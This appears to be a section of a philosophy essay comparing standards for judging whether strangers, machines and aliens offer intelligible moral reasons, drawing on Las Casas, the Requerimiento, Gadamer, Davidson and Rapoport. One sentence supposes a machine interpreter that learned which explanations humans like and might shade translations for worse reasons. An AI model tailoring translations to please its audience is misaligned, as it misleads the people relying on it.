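### Other standards

If requiring a reason to make sense to ordinary humans is too narrow a test, we could require it to make sense to someone else instead. The table compares the main candidates.

| A reason must make sense to | Whom this admits | Whom it excludes | How to check |
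|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as they are now | The talking car | The sofa-guards, and many strangers at a first meeting | Ask many people, including some with nothing to gain |
| Any rational being | Beings whose reasons depend on no particular body or history | Perhaps parents who favour their own children | By argument only, since we can't consult all rational beings |
| The speaker's own community | The sofa-guards, if they understand one another | Lone dissenters | See whether members reject some explanations as well as accepting others |
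| Humans who have learned, or who have an interpreter | The aliens who condemn waking a sleeper, and perhaps the sofa-guards | Beings that no human or interpreter could learn to follow | See whether learners can predict new verdicts, and let the speakers correct them |
| Both sides | Strangers who can follow our reasons as we follow theirs | Beings that can't follow ours, or whose reasons we can't follow | Have each side restate the other's reason until the other accepts it |

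Kant's followers would probably favour appealing to what any rational being could understand, which sounds like the least parochial choice. But this could mean that every rational being must be able to see the point of a reason, or only that some rational being could. The stricter version might rule out a mother who saves her own child first, if somewhere there are rational beings that never have children and can't see why she would. It would also rule out the sofa-guards, because we are rational beings and we don't understand them. The looser version rules out hardly anything, since we can always suppose that some rational being would understand the sofa-guards. In practice, a philosopher who says what any rational being could understand is reporting what he and his colleagues can understand, and the panel at Valladolid would have made the same kind of claim with equal confidence.

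We can at least observe the speaker's own community. If the sofa-guards accept some explanations of why a sofa matters and laugh at others, their practice has standards that a newcomer can get wrong, which is good evidence that there is something to learn. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they are copies of one program. Judging intelligibility by the speaker's community can also exclude reformers. The First Robot Existentialist would fail this standard if the other machines were content and thought its question absurd, as would an early abolitionist whose neighbours all thought him mad. Even strangers who pass may be unable to discuss anything with us, so passing shows that they have a morality but not whether we can share a moral life with them.

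Allowing for learning looks much more promising. Lazurca (2022), in *Modelling Speech and Speakers*, compares Davidson's account of conversation with that of the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Both thought that a real dialogue can change the people in it. In Gadamer's words, "we do not remain what we were". But on Lazurca's reading, Davidson asks only that two people come to agree on what a speaker's words mean as they talk, while Gadamer thinks they must already share some practices. Lazurca argues that Gadamer's requirement, though more demanding, allows people to understand greater differences. This fits ordinary experience. Somebody who has cooked, mourned and argued with a foreign family for ten years can understand things about them that a visitor with a good dictionary can't. Somebody might similarly come to understand the sofa-guards by helping them look after the sofas for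 a few years.

We could test whether a human apprentice had learned anything from living among the machines by giving her twenty new cases. In half of them, the machines condemn what someone did to a sofa. If she guessed at random, she would get eighteen or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. A score that high would show that the machines' verdicts follow a pattern a human can pick up, but not that she saw any point in them. We should also ask her what would change the machines' minds, and whether she could explain to the rest of us what they are afraid of losing.

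Interpreters may also improve what they translate. Las Casas did this out of sympathy, but an interpreter hired by the strangers, or a machine that had learned which explanations humans like, might do it for worse reasons. Two interpreters working separately would be safer than one, and the strangers should be able to say when a translation is wrong. It is harder to say how long we should keep trying. If good interpreters had found no explanation after thirty years, we could reasonably stop expecting one, though their failure would not prove that none existed.

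All these standards test whether the strangers are intelligible to us, but not whether we are intelligible to them. From 1513 Spanish commanders carried a document called the Requerimiento, which told the peoples of the Americas that the Pope had granted their lands to Spain and that they must submit or face war. The commanders read it aloud in Spanish, often without an interpreter, and sometimes in villages whose people had already fled. Las Casas wrote that he didn't know whether to laugh or cry. The Spaniards would not have counted as moral peers if recognition had required them to be intelligible to the people they addressed.

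Much of what we do might puzzle a careful stranger. Grau mentions the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A dead body feels nothing and has no plans, yet nearly all of us would be horrified if someone served one as food. The sofa-guards might reasonably ask why we are so worried about corpses. We would talk about respect, the person who used to be there, and what the family would feel. If they couldn't follow any of this, we wouldn't think we had lost our claim to be their equals, but we might become a little less confident in calling their concern for sofas unintelligible.

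A mutual standard fits the idea of a moral peer best, because peers have to answer each other's claims. It is also fairly easy to apply. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport suggested in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) that before two opponents argue, each should state the other's position in a way the other accepts. A machine could state the grieving parents' position this way, and they could try to state the machine's, without either side having to be persuaded.

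A strict mutual standard is hard to apply when only one side understands the other. Suppose some aliens can state our reasons better than we can and answer every complaint in terms we accept, but we can make nothing of their own deepest concerns. By that standard they would not be our peers, but it would be odd to hold this against them when the failure is ours. They might also wonder whether to count us as their peers, since we would be to them roughly what a ten-year-old is to her parents. We would want them to keep explaining for a good while before they gave up on us, and to let us object in the meantime to what they did to us. We seem to owe the sofa-guards at least the same patience and the same chance to object.
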